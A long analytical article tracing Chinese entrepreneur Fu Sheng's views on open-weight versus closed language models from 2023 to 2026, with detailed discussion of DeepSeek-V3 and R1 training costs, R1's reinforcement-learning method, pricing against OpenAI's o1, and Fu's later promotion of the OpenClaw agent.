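# Fu Sheng's commentary on DeepSeek and its open-source reasoning models

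## Fu Sheng's case for open models before DeepSeek-V3, 2023 to November 2024

Fu Sheng (傅盛) is a Chinese software entrepreneur, the founder and chief executive of Cheetah Mobile and chairman of OrionStar, which makes service robots. He worked at the security company Qihoo 360 before becoming head of Keniu Software in 2009. According to the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, Keniu merged with Kingsoft Security in November 2010, and the merged firm renamed itself Cheetah Mobile in March 2014 and listed in New York that May. Its phone app Clean Master passed a billion downloads. Around 2016 the company moved into AI and robots with OrionStar, which it had acquired by early 2024. Fu already had a commercial interest in such models when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. His company built products on language models, including other firms' models,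 and he had said publicly that the free ones were usually good enough.

A language model's parameters are the numbers that store what it has learned, and its size is usually given as their count in billions (B). An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The press mostly calls such models "open source", which overstates their openness. The Financial Times' *We're a long way from truly open-source AI* pointed out that users of Meta's Llama 3 can adapt the model but cannot see its training data and know too little to rebuild it from scratch. A closed model is available only through its maker's own service, usually for a fee. Developers connect their programs to it through an API and pay for each million tokens (pieces of words) read or written. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and it can be closed, like OpenAI's o1,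 or open-weight, like DeepSeek-R1.

### What Cheetah Mobile needed from models

Fu set out his business position on 7 June 2024, on Cheetah Mobile's first earnings call since November 2021. Cheetah was moving from consumer apps to selling to businesses. In the prepared remarks, which appear in MarketBeat's *Cheetah Mobile Q1 2024 Earnings Report* (2024), he said the company had trained a 14B model from scratch and was fine-tuning nearly all the leading open-weight models (training them further for particular uses). It was staying with models of around 10B parameters and avoiding large upfront spending on GPUs, the chips used to train and run models. In the long run, it planned to make its money from robots and related services.

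His company's finances alone would have pushed Fu toward open models. Quarterly revenue was 190 million yuan, and the adjusted operating loss had widened to 66 million yuan from 42 million a year earlier, mainly because of spending on language models. A company of that size could not have competed to train the largest models.

In the machine-translated transcript in Statementdog's *Cheetah Mobile Inc (CMCM) 2024 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2024), an analyst asked Fu how Cheetah would cope with the restrictions on high-end chips in China. He replied that a model of just over 10B parameters needs perhaps one good server, and that he had long expected a flourishing open-source community to produce more and more models that were good enough. He said this was now happening, so he was "not so worried about the chip issue". He thought the supply of language models already met the market's demand.

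Another analyst asked why any company would still run a model on its own machines when cloud firms kept cutting prices and gave some models away. Fu cited data security. He said a company that uses a model seriously gives it internal documents, some of them sensitive, and large companies do not want those to leave the company. They also know that model makers are running out of internet text and would find corporate files useful. According to Fu, practically every customer above a certain size asked for private deployment, meaning a copy of the model on its own servers or in an isolated part of a cloud. An open-weight model allows this, while a customer who wants to deploy a closed model privately has to persuade its maker.

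Cheetah sold the software that connects a model to a customer's own systems. Fu's example was a housing-fund service for a local government. The first installation took a long time, and the second took two or three weeks. When a better model appeared, Cheetah could switch to it and keep the connecting software, so Fu could welcome other people's progress without paying for it. Cheaper models also helped Cheetah by lowering the price of something it needed. The obvious danger was that models would become so capable that customers no longer needed a company in between. Fu replied that even a very good model would lack knowledge of a particular company's administrative procedures. That was a reasonable answer in 2024, though it depends on how easily a model can be given that information.

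### The "stupid tax"

A month later Fu made the same case much more rudely. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held in Shanghai from 4 to 6 July 2024, he called paying for a closed model a "stupid tax" (智商税, literally "IQ tax"), Chinese slang for money people lose by being gullible. TMTPost reported this in English in *Cheetah Mobile CEO Calls Paid Closed Large Model as "Stupid Tax"* (2024), which the brokerage site Moomoo reposted on 8 July. Fu was criticising companies that spend millions a year on licences and API fees and end up with a showpiece their employees cannot use.

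Fu was more moderate than the slogan in the rest of his comments to TMTPost, saying, "I am not entirely inclined towards the open-source camp." Closed models might be slightly better, he said, because their makers put so much money and labour into them, and no open-weight model had overtaken GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, in overall ability. But he added that open models were often sufficient and were improving fast. He compared the researchers and small companies who use them to an army of ants, whose combined feedback adds up to a good deal. He wanted open and closed models to develop side by side and did not expect either to fall far behind.

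Fu was very probably answering Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, which then sold a closed model called ERNIE. Li spoke at the same conference on 4 July. According to TMTPost's April 2025 article *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless*, Li described open models in July 2024 as an "intellectual tax", which is almost certainly the same Chinese phrase that Fu used. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the evidence is circumstantial because TMTPost's report of Fu's remark does not mention Li, and the Yicai news agency's report of Li's speech does not contain the phrase.

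Li had been making his case since the spring. *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* (Liu, 2024) reported an internal speech of 11 April in which he rejected the comparison with open software such as Linux. He argued that outsiders can read and improve Linux's code but can't make sense of a model's parameters, and that Llama remained Meta's product however many people downloaded it. He also gave a commercial reason, "Being closed source allows us to make money" (TechNode, 2024), and said that money attracts computing power and talent.

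In Shanghai, Li also argued against open models on cost, according to *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (Liu, 2024). He said that a closed model is stronger than an open one of the same size, so an open model needs more parameters to match it, which makes each answer slower and more expensive to produce. He saw a use for open models in teaching and research, but said a business that has to watch its costs should use a closed one.

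Li's arithmetic is sound if open models do need more parameters to equal closed ones. The computing needed for each token grows roughly in line with the number of parameters in use, so an open model that needs twice as many costs about twice as much to run. Fu partly accepted the premise, saying closed models might be slightly better. But Li was comparing the cost of reaching a given quality, while Fu was concerned with the cost of doing a given job. A help desk for housing-fund applicants, for example, does not need GPT-4. If a 14B model on one server can do that job, it hardly matters that a closed model of the same size would do it better.

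One user's experience partly supports both Fu and Li. Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024) described Liu Ming, a designer in Zhejiang who found closed models too expensive and too risky. He settled on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-72B, which he judged as accurate as the closed alternatives. That supports Fu, but Qwen-72B is about five times the size of the model Cheetah had trained, and needing a model that large to match closed ones is roughly what Li had described.

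Fu's case was weaker on price. Baidu's management told investors that it had made three lightweight ERNIE models free to call in May 2024 and sharply cut the price of its two flagships in July (Statementdog, *百度 (BIDU) 2024 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2024). Fu's remark in June that most free models were open-weight left out free closed models such as Baidu's. In the Gartner note *中国大语言模型启动价格战,推动人工智能加速上云*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2024) put the price cuts at more than 90% for several Chinese vendors. They expected little effect on businesses in the short term, partly because customers had few choices about where to run the models. Over time, they expected companies to move their AI work from their own machines to the cloud, the opposite of what Fu was selling.

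An open-weight model is not free either. Someone has to buy and maintain the server, and a private server costs the same whether it is idle or busy. For a company with light use and nothing confidential to protect, the closed API could easily have been cheaper in the summer of 2024. Fu's security argument still holds, because price cuts don't address security, but the word "stupid" is not justified.

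Cheetah did not follow the slogan itself. On the 17 December earnings call, included in MarketBeat's *Cheetah Mobile Q3 2024 Earnings Report* (2024), Fu told investors that some of the robots' features relied on "advanced models through API calls". He did not name the models, and an API can serve either open-weight or closed ones. But Cheetah was at least calling models through an API when it thought that worthwhile, alongside the models it trained itself.

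Nearly everyone in this dispute was arguing for what they sold. Zhou Hongyi, who ran Qihoo 360 when Fu worked there, had already called the claim that open models are inferior "nonsense" in April, according to Caixin. Longport's *Alibaba Cloud's Zhou Jingren* (2024) reported that Alibaba Cloud's technology chief, Zhou Jingren, restated his company's commitment to open models at the Shanghai conference on 5 July. Alibaba rents out the computers on which people run them. Li and Fu agreed that applications mattered most. 周, 史 and colleagues (2024), writing in the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao*, quoted Li telling the conference that a foundation model without applications is worth nothing, an argument Fu could also have used to sell robots.

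The figures support Fu's position over Li's on whether one side would pull far ahead. In September 2024 Li told staff that the gap between models would widen, according to Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024). But the gap between the best and tenth-best models shrank from 12% to 5%, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in Bank of China's *中美人工智能赋能产业发展的现状、趋势及政策建议* (2025). This runs counter to Li's forecast, though it does not directly compare open and closed models. By March 2025 Fortune (2025) was reporting that Baidu would open its own ERNIE models.

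### Belief, data and engineering

During these years, Fu gave several explanations of what made one model better than another if models were becoming an ingredient. His explanations are not fully consistent.

In one speech, Fu called ChatGPT a victory of belief in a technology rather than of technology itself. Moomoo's summary, *猎豹移动傅盛:训练大模型就像"炼丹",敢于投钱才能把ChatGPT做出来*, gives no date, venue or original outlet. The speech probably dates from 2023 or the first half of 2024, because a copy of the summary existed by 9 August 2024 and Fu mentioned the "war of a hundred models", the crowd of Chinese rivals that followed ChatGPT. He said OpenAI believed that with enough language data a model would suddenly understand and speak, as a child does. He compared training to alchemy because nobody knows how the batch will turn out until it is finished, and said only people who dare to believe and to pay will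 see it through. On this view, the scarce resource is nerve backed by a large budget. Fu admired that in OpenAI but, sensibly, did not try to imitate it at Cheetah.

In November 2024, Fu Sheng argued that data is the scarce resource and determines which AI developer wins. He reasoned that rivals buy the same Nvidia chips and use similar algorithms, so neither chips nor algorithms can explain why one of them wins.

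The reasoning depends on its first two steps, and the first was shaky. Companies that can buy the same kind of chip cannot necessarily buy the same number, and Chinese firms could not freely buy the best kind, as the analyst had reminded Fu in June. Li drew the opposite conclusion that autumn. Sun (2024), in *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S*, reported that Li named computing power as a critical factor in which models succeed. Fu's reasoning also applies to data. Anyone can collect text from the public internet, so it should give no company an advantage, and only data that others cannot get should do so, such as the corporate documents he had talked about in June. Fu again had a commercial interest in the conclusion, since he mentioned on the December call that Cheetah had recently introduced AirDS, a service that helps companies with data for their AI applications.

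Fu's last known comments on the subject before V3 also come from that call, nine days before DeepSeek released the model. Cheetah had released its own open-weight model in November, a mixture of experts with eight parts of 7B parameters each, which uses only some of the parts for any one token. Fu now said that most of the effort would shift to agents, systems in which a model uses tools and takes several steps to finish a task, because developing them cost much less than training language models.

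Earlier on the same call, an analyst had asked how far Chinese robot makers lagged behind the leaders abroad. Fu answered in Chinese that they were not far behind, and gave language models as an example. He said that once someone makes a breakthrough in an algorithm, others can learn it without much difficulty. The hard part, he said, is the engineering needed to make the method work at scale, feed it more data and train it more efficiently. He thought Chinese teams were at least level with foreign ones in engineering, and perhaps ahead. If they had a weakness, he said, it was in coming up with truly original methods, though they followed very quickly once somebody else had found one.

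The difference between this answer and the November argument matters for DeepSeek. If data is the deciding factor, a lab with no special data and no better chips should not be able to pull ahead through cleverer algorithms and tighter engineering, and one that did would count heavily against Fu's November argument. The December answer is compatible with a Chinese lab training a strong model unusually efficiently, because Fu thought Chinese teams were good at that kind of work. But he had just told investors that an original method from such a lab, good enough for foreign rivals to copy, would be hard to come by.

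## The DeepSeek-V3 and R1 releases and what Fu Sheng said of them, December 2024 to March 2025

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, nine days after Fu had told investors that Chinese teams were strong at engineering and weaker at original methods. Liang Wenfeng, who had made his money in quantitative trading, founded the lab in Hangzhou in 2023 and ran it without big-name investors. DeepSeek's V2 model had already set off the Chinese price war of May 2024, according to Xinmin Weekly's *AI大模型之战* (2025). DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. By 27 January its app had passed ChatGPT to become the top free app on Apple's US App Store, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek AI assistant surpasses ChatGPT on US App Store* (2025).

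No known post or video by Fu from those weeks discusses DeepSeek. His earliest traceable comments on V3 and R1 are from Cheetah Mobile's *CMCM Q4 2024 Earnings Call* on 26 March 2025. An AI agent read his prepared remarks and software translated the answers to analysts, so his exact wording is uncertain. The transcript labels the person answering only as a company representative. This was almost certainly Fu, because the only other executive introduced was the finance chief, and the speaker refers to his own recent interview and to views he had held for two years.

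In the prepared remarks, Fu said Cheetah had added DeepSeek to its voice robots. His team had also used it to turn his account on the messaging app WeChat into a "virtual Fu Sheng" that answers readers' questions. He said this had brought many more followers but gave no number.

### The cost of V3 and R1

One analyst asked whether DeepSeek had made AI cheap enough for large-scale use. Fu said the conditions were now in place, but that low cost mattered less than R1 being among the best reasoning models and available to anyone for free. His emphasis was sensible, because many people had misread the famous cost figure.

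DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the figure by multiplying the hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The table applies the same price to R1 and to Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024.

| Training run | GPU-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3, extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
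| V3, final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3, total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1, further training on top of V3 | 147,000 | $0.294 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30,840,000 | $61.7 million |

DeepSeek's report says the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips, 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with US export rules.

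Llama 3.1 405B took about eleven times as many GPU-hours as V3, mostly because it uses about eleven times as many parameters for each token. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens read, and both models read about 15 trillion tokens. Llama uses all of its 405B parameters for every token, while V3, a mixture of experts, uses only 37B of its 671B. Mixtures of experts were not new (Cheetah had released one itself in November). The hard part was getting such a large one to train stably and fast on chips with slow connections, which DeepSeek did partly by doing much of the arithmetic at lower precision. Fu had credited Chinese teams with this sort of engineering in December.

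The research firm SemiAnalysis objected to the way people were using the $5.576 million figure. In *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), it estimated that DeepSeek and Liang's hedge fund had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and that their servers had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek has not published accounts that would settle this outside estimate. The estimate doesn't contradict the $5.576 million, which is about what a rival might pay for the computing to repeat V3's final run. Becoming a lab capable of designing V3 would take far more money.

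Press comparisons often mixed these things up. Xinmin Weekly compared V3's cost with $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. That figure looks like the Stanford AI Index's estimate for the original 2023 GPT-4, so the magazine was probably comparing V3 with a model almost two years older.

Others cited V3's training cost as R1's. Gibney (2025) noted in *中国廉价、开放的人工智能模型DeepSeek让科学家们兴奋不已* that DeepSeek had not published R1's training cost when it released the model. Guo, Yang and colleagues first reported it, as $294,000, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in Nature in September 2025. This covers only turning V3 into a reasoning model, so the two training runs together cost about $5.9 million.

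### How open R1 is

Fu called R1 "completely open" and said it let every manufacturer have a large model with "independent intellectual property rights", a stock phrase in Chinese industrial policy. Both claims are exaggerated, though R1 was unusually open for such a strong model.

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, a short, permissive licence common in ordinary software. Anyone may use, change and sell the model without paying, provided they keep the copyright notice. According to TechNode, DeepSeek had previously used its own licence but dropped it because developers found non-standard terms harder to understand. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that users may also train new models on R1's answers. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to train competing models.

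The licence only gives permission to use and adapt R1, though, and DeepSeek still holds the copyright. A robot maker that adapts R1 owns at most its own additions. But it can keep running its copy whatever DeepSeek later does, and that independence from a supplier matters more to a company like Cheetah than ownership would.

DeepSeek did not release R1's training data, which is why Gibney described the model as open-weight and not fully open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a standard for AI in October 2024. It requires the complete code, the parameters and transparency about the training data, as the Chinese policy brief *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次* (2025) explains. R1 clearly meets only the requirement on parameters. In February 2025 DeepSeek announced that it would release more of its code, but Kowatek's *DeepSeek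 goes beyond “open weights” AI with plans for source code release* noted that it was unclear whether this would include the training code. DeepSeek then published several of the software components it uses to train and run models, but not everything needed to reproduce R1. TechNode had repeated an incorrect report from the Chinese outlet iThome that DeepSeek had fully opened R1's "training source".

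"Every manufacturer" also needs some qualification. R1's 671B parameters take up about 670 gigabytes just to store at one byte each, which is more than the combined memory of a standard server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. In June 2024, Fu had recommended a much smaller setup, a 14B model on one good server. DeepSeek did release six smaller models, from 1.5B to 70B, made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. A company of Cheetah's size could run those easily, but they are weaker than R1.

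Arguably the most valuable thing DeepSeek gave away was the method. OpenAI had announced its first o1 model in September 2024 without explaining how it trained it. DeepSeek described its own approach in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), starting with an experimental model called R1-Zero. The researchers took the base version of V3 and applied reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good results and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. They gave it no worked examples of reasoning to copy. The procedure goes as follows:

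1. The model gets a problem with a checkable answer, such as a competition maths question or a programming task, and writes several attempts.
2. A simple program scores each attempt. It compares the final maths answer with the correct one or runs the code against tests, and it also checks that the model has put its working in the right place.
3. The training software compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If attempt *i* has reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is *Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).
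4. The software adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If the model makes four attempts and only one is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, which gives the correct attempt an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. Earlier methods used a second large model to estimate how well an attempt should have gone. Comparing attempts within the group replaces that model, which saves a lot of computing.

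Over thousands of such steps, R1-Zero began to write longer workings, check them and go back to try something else, because attempts that did so were more often right. Its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But its workings were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the team first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning, then trained on about 800,000 selected answers, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1.

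This result fits poorly with Fu's November argument about data, because R1-Zero's gains came from problems with checkable answers and a better way of using them. His December remark about original methods holds up better, since OpenAI had already shown that this kind of training could work. But DeepSeek had to work out its own method, which foreign researchers were soon copying.

### OpenAI and the price of a reasoning model

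On the call, Fu mentioned ChatGPT alongside DeepSeek as one of the advanced models that Cheetah's robots use, which suggests the company was still willing to use closed models where it could. He said nothing about OpenAI as a business.

DeepSeek had updated V3 two days earlier, and Fu said his team had already tested the new version. He said it was as good at programming as "top-notch cloud-based coding", which is probably a mistranslation of Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. He also said that in many respects it performed much like paid closed models. He gave no test results, so this is one customer's impression.

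The price difference is much easier to check. DeepSeek charged 16 yuan (about $2.19) per million output tokens for R1 and 4 yuan (about $0.55) per million input tokens, or 1 yuan (about $0.14) for recently processed input, according to the newspaper feature *DeepSeek霸屏 谁是“大赢家”？* (2025). OpenAI charged $60, $15 and $7.50 for o1. R1 cost about a twenty-seventh as much for ordinary use and less than a fiftieth for repeated text, which fits the range of one twenty-fifth to one fiftieth in Caixin's *Open Source Success Drives Openness in the Global AI Race* (2025). An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would cost about 2 cents from R1 and 60 cents from o1.

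A lower price does not prove that costs were lower by as much, because OpenAI may have been taking a large margin and DeepSeek a small one or none. This matters less to buyers because R1's weights are open. Other companies can host the model, so customers could have gone elsewhere if DeepSeek had raised its price far above the cost of running it.

Fu told the analysts he had "always believed" that open models would not be inferior to closed ones. This slightly overstated what he had told TMTPost in July 2024, when he allowed that closed models might be a little better but predicted that open models would be good enough and would not fall far behind. That prediction had held up well by March 2025.

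### Nvidia's fall and the demand for chips

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss any American company had suffered. Investors feared that if DeepSeek could train a leading model so cheaply, AI companies would need fewer chips. DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier, but American investors had mostly not noticed it until then.

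The main argument against the sell-off was that cheaper AI would lead people to use much more of it. Levie (2025), who runs the American software company Box, suggested in *Aaron Levie on DeepSeek* that if AI becomes ten times as efficient today, demand in five years could be a hundred times as great. With a hundred times as many tasks, each needing a tenth of the computing, total chip use would rise tenfold. This estimate depends on the hundredfold increase in demand, which Levie did not derive from anything. If demand grew only fivefold, chip use would halve.

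Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argued in March that investors had misunderstood R1, because a model that reasons uses 100 times as much computing as one that does not, the Chinese portal NetEase reported. Reasoning does use more computing, since a model that writes 5,000 tokens of working before a 500-token answer produces eleven times as much text as one that answers at once. A hundredfold increase would require far longer working, and Huang had a commercial interest in the claim because Nvidia sells the chips.

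Fortune (2025) reported in late February that DeepSeek's success had not appeared to hurt Nvidia, which had just announced record quarterly revenue. But that quarter ended on 26 January, the day before the crash, so the revenue did not reflect customers' reaction. Nvidia's forecast of higher sales in the next quarter was better evidence.

On the call, Fu predicted that computing power would become as standard a resource for companies as their staff, and would take over much of the work people do. He did not mention Nvidia. If his prediction is right, the world will need many more chips, though not necessarily Nvidia's.

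He also said that a shortage of computing power pushes researchers to try more algorithmic ideas. V3's design offers some support for this claim. DeepSeek set aside part of each H800 to handle traffic between chips and overlapped calculation with communication, measures that would have mattered less on unrestricted hardware. Liang, however, told the Chinese outlet 暗涌Waves in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

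### What DeepSeek changed for Chinese AI companies

Fu was most enthusiastic about what DeepSeek meant for Chinese startups. He said that before DeepSeek, people building AI applications in China could not use the best models, and now they had something almost as good. This is a stronger point than the one about price, because OpenAI had begun blocking access to its API from mainland China in July 2024. For many Chinese developers, the practical alternative to R1 was a weaker domestic model, even if they were willing to pay for o1.

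He therefore predicted that only a few firms would go on competing to build large language models and that nearly all the others would become application companies. He added that small and medium-sized companies had never needed to train models. Cheetah had trained models itself, and Fu told the same analysts that this experience had helped it develop its new robot software. He may well be right on both counts, but the experience was expensive, and Cheetah has good reason to hope that other companies will supply the models. The segment that holds its AI and robot businesses lost 474 million yuan in 2024 on revenue of 290 million, according to Cheetah Mobile's *Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2024 Unaudited Consolidated Financial Results* (2025). About 153 million of the loss was a write-down of goodwill, the premium paid for businesses it had bought.

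Levie had made the same argument in January, saying that as models become cheap, more of the value goes to whoever builds useful products on them. Although Levie and Fu both run companies that sell such products, the argument is plausible. But cheap models help competitors as much as they help Cheetah. Fu accepted this when another analyst asked what would protect his robots from larger rivals. He said that with so much technology now open, no single technique could protect them, and Cheetah would have to rely on improving its products faster.

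Other Chinese entrepreneurs had commented much earlier, and their statements are easier to trace. Feng Ji, whose studio made the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, wrote on Weibo on 26 January that DeepSeek might be an achievement on the scale of the nation's destiny (国运). He praised R1 as powerful, cheap, open and free, reasons that overlapped with Fu's, but the Chinese media picked up and argued over the phrase 国运 instead.

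Zhou Hongyi, Fu's former boss at Qihoo 360, lectured on DeepSeek at Tsinghua University on 25 February to about 3,000 people in the hall and online. Gu (2025) reported the lecture for the news site Huanqiu in *周鸿祎受邀到清华授课 解读DeepSeek如何重塑全球AI格局*. Zhou said R1 had confirmed his earlier predictions, including that open models would catch up with closed ones, and had ended China's "war of a hundred models". Like Fu, he expected a boom in applications. He also warned companies against expecting one large model to solve all their problems, and advised them to build specialised models on top of DeepSeek.

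Gu's article reports all this without quoting an outside source. It ends with Zhou's recommendation of Nano AI, a 360 product that runs R1, and the claim that it is better to use than DeepSeek's own app. In early 2025, such comments often spread this way, with a well-known founder praising DeepSeek and a news site reporting the praise along with a mention of the founder's product. Fu's "stupid tax" remark had also spread through a news site the previous summer. His March 2025 remarks were more careful. He made them to a handful of analysts two months after the excitement began, and no Chinese news report of them has surfaced.

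## What Fu Sheng has said since April 2025, and how events compare

Fu's next traceable comments on DeepSeek came on Cheetah Mobile's 19 June 2025 earnings call. Software translated the answers, and the transcript attributes most of them to an "Unknown Executive". The speaker was probably Fu, since he mentions having praised open-source AI in his short videos for two or three years.

By now Fu was treating DeepSeek as an ordinary tool. When an analyst asked how Cheetah chose between open models and its own, he said most companies used whichever worked better. Tencent had put DeepSeek into its chatbot Yuanbao, and he said Baidu used open-source resources too. He said Google and OpenAI might still insist on building everything themselves, but Cheetah would not develop a model if it could find a suitable open one.

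Cheetah had stopped pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, for two models, apparently the 14B model and the mixture of experts from November 2024. It stopped because training on that scale made little sense for a company of its size. The transcript attributes this explanation to the finance chief, but the speaker refers back to his own earlier answers about robots, so it was more likely Fu. The quarterly loss in the segment that holds Cheetah's AI business had fallen to 46 million yuan from 82 million a year earlier, partly because it spent less on computing. Fu had defended the value of training models only three months before, so the decision to stop pre-training is good evidence that he meant what he said about relying on other people's models.

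He also said that response speed mattered more than anything else about a robot's model. Someone at a desk will wait while a model writes an article, but a person talking to a robot may walk away after five seconds. This limits how useful R1 could be to Cheetah, because a reasoning model running at 50 tokens a second needs 100 seconds to write 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers.

### Data as the deciding factor

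On the same call, Fu repeated his view from November 2024 that data matters more than computing power or algorithms, but he argued for it better. He called data "the core determinant". Many Chinese and American companies can train a model, he said, because the papers and open models are available to anyone, but very few can change a model's underlying design. Most companies therefore have to get their advantage from data about how customers use a product in a particular setting, which they can use to improve even an open model. He thought this was why Tencent was promoting Yuanbao so heavily.

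This is plausible for companies that adapt models, because adapting one takes far less computing than training one from scratch. It is much less plausible for the labs that make them. Tencent already had its own language model and more than a billion WeChat users, and it still put DeepSeek's model into Yuanbao. If user data were what made a model good, Tencent should not have needed DeepSeek's.

Fu's own example was self-driving cars. He said Google had started with the stronger models, but Tesla now offered the better experience because it had so many cars on the road collecting data. This was a poor example in June 2025, because Google's sister company Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, while Tesla's customers still had to supervise their cars.

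Cheetah's experience didn't support him much either. Earlier on the call, he had said he couldn't credit the data its robots had collected with contributing much to its products. A car records a driver's steering and braking in a form a machine can use directly, but it is hard to turn a waiter's or a porter's work into instructions for a robot. Some robot companies were building "data factories" to solve this. Fu expected no commercial product from them within three years and said Cheetah would not invest in one for now.

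### Computing power and the American lead

DataYuan, a Chinese publication about the data industry, interviewed Fu on 16 January 2026 at a World Artificial Intelligence Conference event in Hong Kong, and reported the interview in *AI Hits the "1% Wall"* (2026) on 25 February. Fu said that only China and the United States could train large foundation models at scale, and that the United States was ahead for the time being. He said Chinese companies could maintain a solid standard, but "some gaps" remained between them and the best.

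Just before these remarks, the journalist, not Fu, writes that computing power determines how large a model a company can train and how many chances it gets to improve it. Coming from Fu, this would have been a clear departure from his November 2024 argument that chips don't decide who wins. The journalist also wrote a later sentence attributing the gaps to computing power, data and practical experience.

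DataYuan does attribute a related claim to him. The "scaling law" is the observation that models improve fairly predictably as developers use more parameters, data and computing. Asked whether it was breaking down, Fu said there was still a lot of room for improvement. His evidence was that American companies kept building huge data centres, which would make no commercial sense if there weren't.

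That is weak evidence, because companies also need data centres to run models for their customers, and would need many of them even if the models stopped improving. Heavy spending also mainly shows what the companies believe, and they can be wrong. Fu himself had once described ChatGPT as a victory of belief.

In 2024 Fu was explaining why one company beats another when both have the same chips, whereas in 2026 he was explaining whether larger models would keep getting better. The two views could both be right if everyone could buy as much computing as they wanted, but not everyone can. If larger models do keep getting better, whoever can build the most data centres has an advantage, and Fu had just pointed to the Americans as the ones building them. There is no record of him withdrawing his 2024 argument, but it is very hard to defend once he accepts this.

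OpenAI put much more weight on computing power. In a note from the same month, its intelligence team wrote that Chinese models had caught up quickly in 2024 but made uneven progress in 2025 because American export controls limited access to chips. The note, which NetEase's *OpenAI 内部报告* reprints with a commentary, cited training delays, outages and late releases. OpenAI competes with these labs, so it is not a neutral judge, but the shortage was real. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written after that year's conference in Shanghai, still described how Chinese companies worked around limited computing power.

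Fu predicted in March 2025 that computing power would become as standard a resource for companies as their staff. Judging only by chip sales, this prediction has held up better. Nvidia's data-centre revenue kept rising after R1 came out, so DeepSeek's efficiency did not cause the collapse in demand that investors had feared in January 2025. Chip sales don't measure how much of the new computing power does work that employees used to do.

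### Agents and the risks of openness

In the DataYuan interview, Fu was cautious about agents. He said customers would not accept a product that was right less than 98% of the time in work such as writing code or analysing finances. If an agent were right 98% of the time at each step, it would complete a task of 20 independent steps correctly only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). To complete the whole task correctly 98% of the time, it would need to be right about 99.9% of the time at each step.

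His solution was to give an agent a narrower job, in which it can be more accurate. He wanted robots to reach 99.9% accuracy before working in commercial settings and 99.99% before entering people's homes. A robot that performs 500 actions a day would make a mistake about every two days at the first standard and every twenty days at the second. To meet these standards, he recommended backup sensors, checks by smaller models and human supervision.

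By March he was promoting OpenClaw, a much less restricted open-source agent that can operate its user's computer. Its Chinese users call it "the lobster". Xinmin Weekly (2026) described Fu as practically OpenClaw's leading spokesman, though it wrongly called him the founder of 360. He had started using OpenClaw in bed after breaking his leg skiing over the Spring Festival. He compared earlier models to a brilliant person with Alzheimer's disease, who could answer any question but would forget to remind you of something the next day.

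Fu demonstrated his agent in a livestream to 550,000 people. It set up a daily news briefing, updated a website in two minutes and told his contacts about the update on WeChat. So many viewers then visited the site that it stopped working. The site had also kept failing earlier, and the agent had traced that fault to a bug in OpenClaw's code and reported it to the developers.

The demonstration is impressive, but one successful livestream can't show how often the agent fails. A wrong message to a customer could do far more harm than a bad news briefing, so by Fu's January standard the agent needs much tighter limits when it messages customers. Fu also had a commercial interest, because Cheetah makes a similar agent called EasyClaw, which DataYuan described as having one-click installation and a free trial. His enthusiasm for OpenClaw is little evidence about open-weight models, because its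 users can connect it to a closed model as well.

Experts from China's industry ministry warned in the same magazine article that OpenClaw's broad default permissions and weak security settings could let attackers steal data or manipulate transactions. The article quotes others on the danger, but not Fu. He does not discuss the misuse, safety or regulation of openly released models in any of his traceable statements. He came closest in June 2025, when the analyst who asked about open models also asked about "security and controllability". Fu called these a basic requirement and went back to response speed. This gap is surprising because he spent years in security software. In 2024 he made a good case that open models protect a customer's documents, but a criminal can run a private copy just as easily, and the developer cannot take it back.

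### How far open models have come

Fu's side of the argument with Robin Li won more support in China than Fu had predicted. On 30 June 2025, less than two weeks after the June call, Baidu released the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models under a permissive licence, although Li had earlier defended closed models. Baidu probably changed course less because of Fu's arguments than because R1 was free, which made it difficult to charge for a model that was no better.

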